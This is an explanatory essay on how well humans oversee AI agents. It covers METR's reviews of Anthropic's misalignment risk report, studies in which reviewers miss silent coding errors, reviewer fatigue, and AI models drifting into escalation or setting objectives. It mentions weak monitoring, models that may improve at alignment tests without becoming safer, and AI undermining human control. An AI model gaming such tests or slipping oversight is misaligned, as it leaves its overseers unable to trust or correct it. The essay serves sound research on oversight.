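In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods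 would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing is not very reassuring about future models. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, the same limits may not control a more capable one. In November, with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR examined the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from July's models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's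 early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses less confidence in the company's safeguards where they would matter most. It rates catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from a severe, undiscovered misalignment that runs through a model's behaviour as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The report considers such a flaw very unlikely to exist.

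Better measurement would help, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just better at the tests.

### How well do people check AI agents?

People who approve actions by class still have to judge unusual requests, check samples and notice when a limit no longer makes sense. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" that makes this work difficult. As a machine becomes more reliable, its operators get less practice, but they still have to take over in the rare cases it can't handle.

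Automation bias makes it even harder for people to keep control. Ghanem cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that both experts and novices stop checking a system that is usually right, and that training doesn't reliably prevent this.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent by asking 36 people who knew the programming language Python to complete six short tasks each. The researchers arranged for the agent to write correct code in a third of the tasks, code that failed an automatic check in another third, and code with a silent error in the rest. A silent error broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

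People readily noticed the errors that made a check fail. They did much worse with the silent ones:

| Group or situation | Silent errors fixed |
|---|---|
| All participants | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First round | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after seeing their first results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Beginners (6 people) | 17% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57% |
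| Task straight after a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Visible failure, then one correct task in between | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error. So asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor way to tell whether they checked properly.

Programming skill helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument that overseers need to be good at the underlying work. A visible failure may make people more careful for only a short time, though the last row of the table is based on just six people.

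Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower checking works better, because fixing an error also takes time. The tasks were short, and the agent was wrong in two-thirds of them, far more often than a useful product would be. People might be even less watchful with an agent that is usually right. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* notes that most experiments in this field use artificial tasks, so there is less evidence about everyday work.

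Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps, participants missed small but important errors. With a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident but weren't meaningfully more accurate.

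*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and finds that sending them more decisions can reduce safety. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions a day. A selective filter sends a reviewer 50 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer stops 90% of those eight, or about seven. A cautious filter sends 500 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, but the exhausted reviewer stops only 40% of the ten, or four. These numbers are invented, and the paper's own results come from a model rather than tests on people, but they illustrate why a company shouldn't assume that requiring more approvals makes its agents safer.

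Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. They describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. They also worry about a feedback loop, because companies may train later models on people's responses, including approvals given without thought. This is a position paper, and the long-term effect on skill is less certain than the errors people make in experiments.

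Some remedies are fairly easy to adopt. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and adding deliberate pauses at important points. Ghanem proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, practise the work without AI, and be tested with planted errors. He also treats a reviewer who never overrules an imperfect machine as a warning sign. If a machine is wrong 2% of the time and its errors are independent, a reviewer who has approved 500 decisions in a row has almost certainly missed an error, because the chance that all 500 were correct is only about 1 in 24,000.

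These findings mostly support approving classes of actions, because people then make fewer decisions and have more time for each. Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, checking a sample of actions constrained by limits would catch more errors than approving every action, but he hasn't tested this. Bainbridge's irony may also apply to whoever sets the limits. For example, a manager who hasn't handled a loan in ten years may not know which limits an agent needs.

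### Letting AI choose the objectives

So far people have at least chosen what they want the machine to do, but they may give up some of that choice too. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Geneva policy centre GCSP, notes that AI agents can increasingly define courses of action as well as carry them out.

In the chapter *AI as Strategist*, RAND researcher Mazarr (2026) imagines rival governments whose AI models advise them on strategy and mostly play against one another. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini several strategy scenarios, had them respond to one another's moves, and then discussed the results with them. The experiments suggested that such models might make dozens of moves a day and get drawn into escalation spirals even when they were aware of the danger. Leaders might then be afraid to take back control because they couldn't keep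 up.

Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because he used few scenarios and only three models. He also thinks leaders may be too proud, and too unsure of the results, to hand strategy over to AI completely. But he sees signs of "cognitive surrender", in which people let AI think for them because thinking for themselves is tiring and uncertain.

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, which introduces a special issue of the business strategy journal *Strategy Science*, argues that organisations will give AI freedom where they can best measure its performance, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. If so, AI would choose sales targets long before it chose a country's war aims. Reid and colleagues likewise report that AI agents struggle with long-term planning, because nobody can quickly check whether a plan is good and early errors build up.

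Gans's economics paper *AI as Strategist*, which is unrelated to Mazarr's chapter of the same title, compares human and AI strategists in a mathematical model. Gans assumes that AI is strong where data are plentiful but less credible on questions of judgement. In the model, AI needs less formal authority where its analysis is better. This suggests that AI could shape an organisation's objectives without anyone deciding to let it, because people would follow its advice anyway.

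Checking a proposed objective is harder than checking an action, because there is no written requirement to compare it with. Suppose a health minister wants patients to wait less, and an AI adviser proposes an average wait below 12 weeks. A hospital would meet that target if 90 patients with minor problems waited eight weeks and ten seriously ill patients waited 40, because the average would be 11.2 weeks. The minister could spot this by asking who waits longest, but she might not think to ask if the same adviser wrote her summary of the results.

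Ghanem would always leave the objective to people, because they are entitled to decide what a system is for and must answer for what it does, not because they choose better. But the minister has little control over the objective if she approves whatever the adviser suggests. She could write down what she wants before she sees its proposal, and ask someone who doesn't use the adviser to look for ways to meet the target without helping patients.

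She has time for this, because a health service doesn't need a new objective every few seconds. The governments Mazarr describes would be under more pressure, since a rival's AI might change its approach dozens of times a day. But a government could let its system respond just as often while people keep the system's objective and forbidden actions fixed for weeks. The government would have to accept losing some exchanges that the system could have won by breaking a limit.
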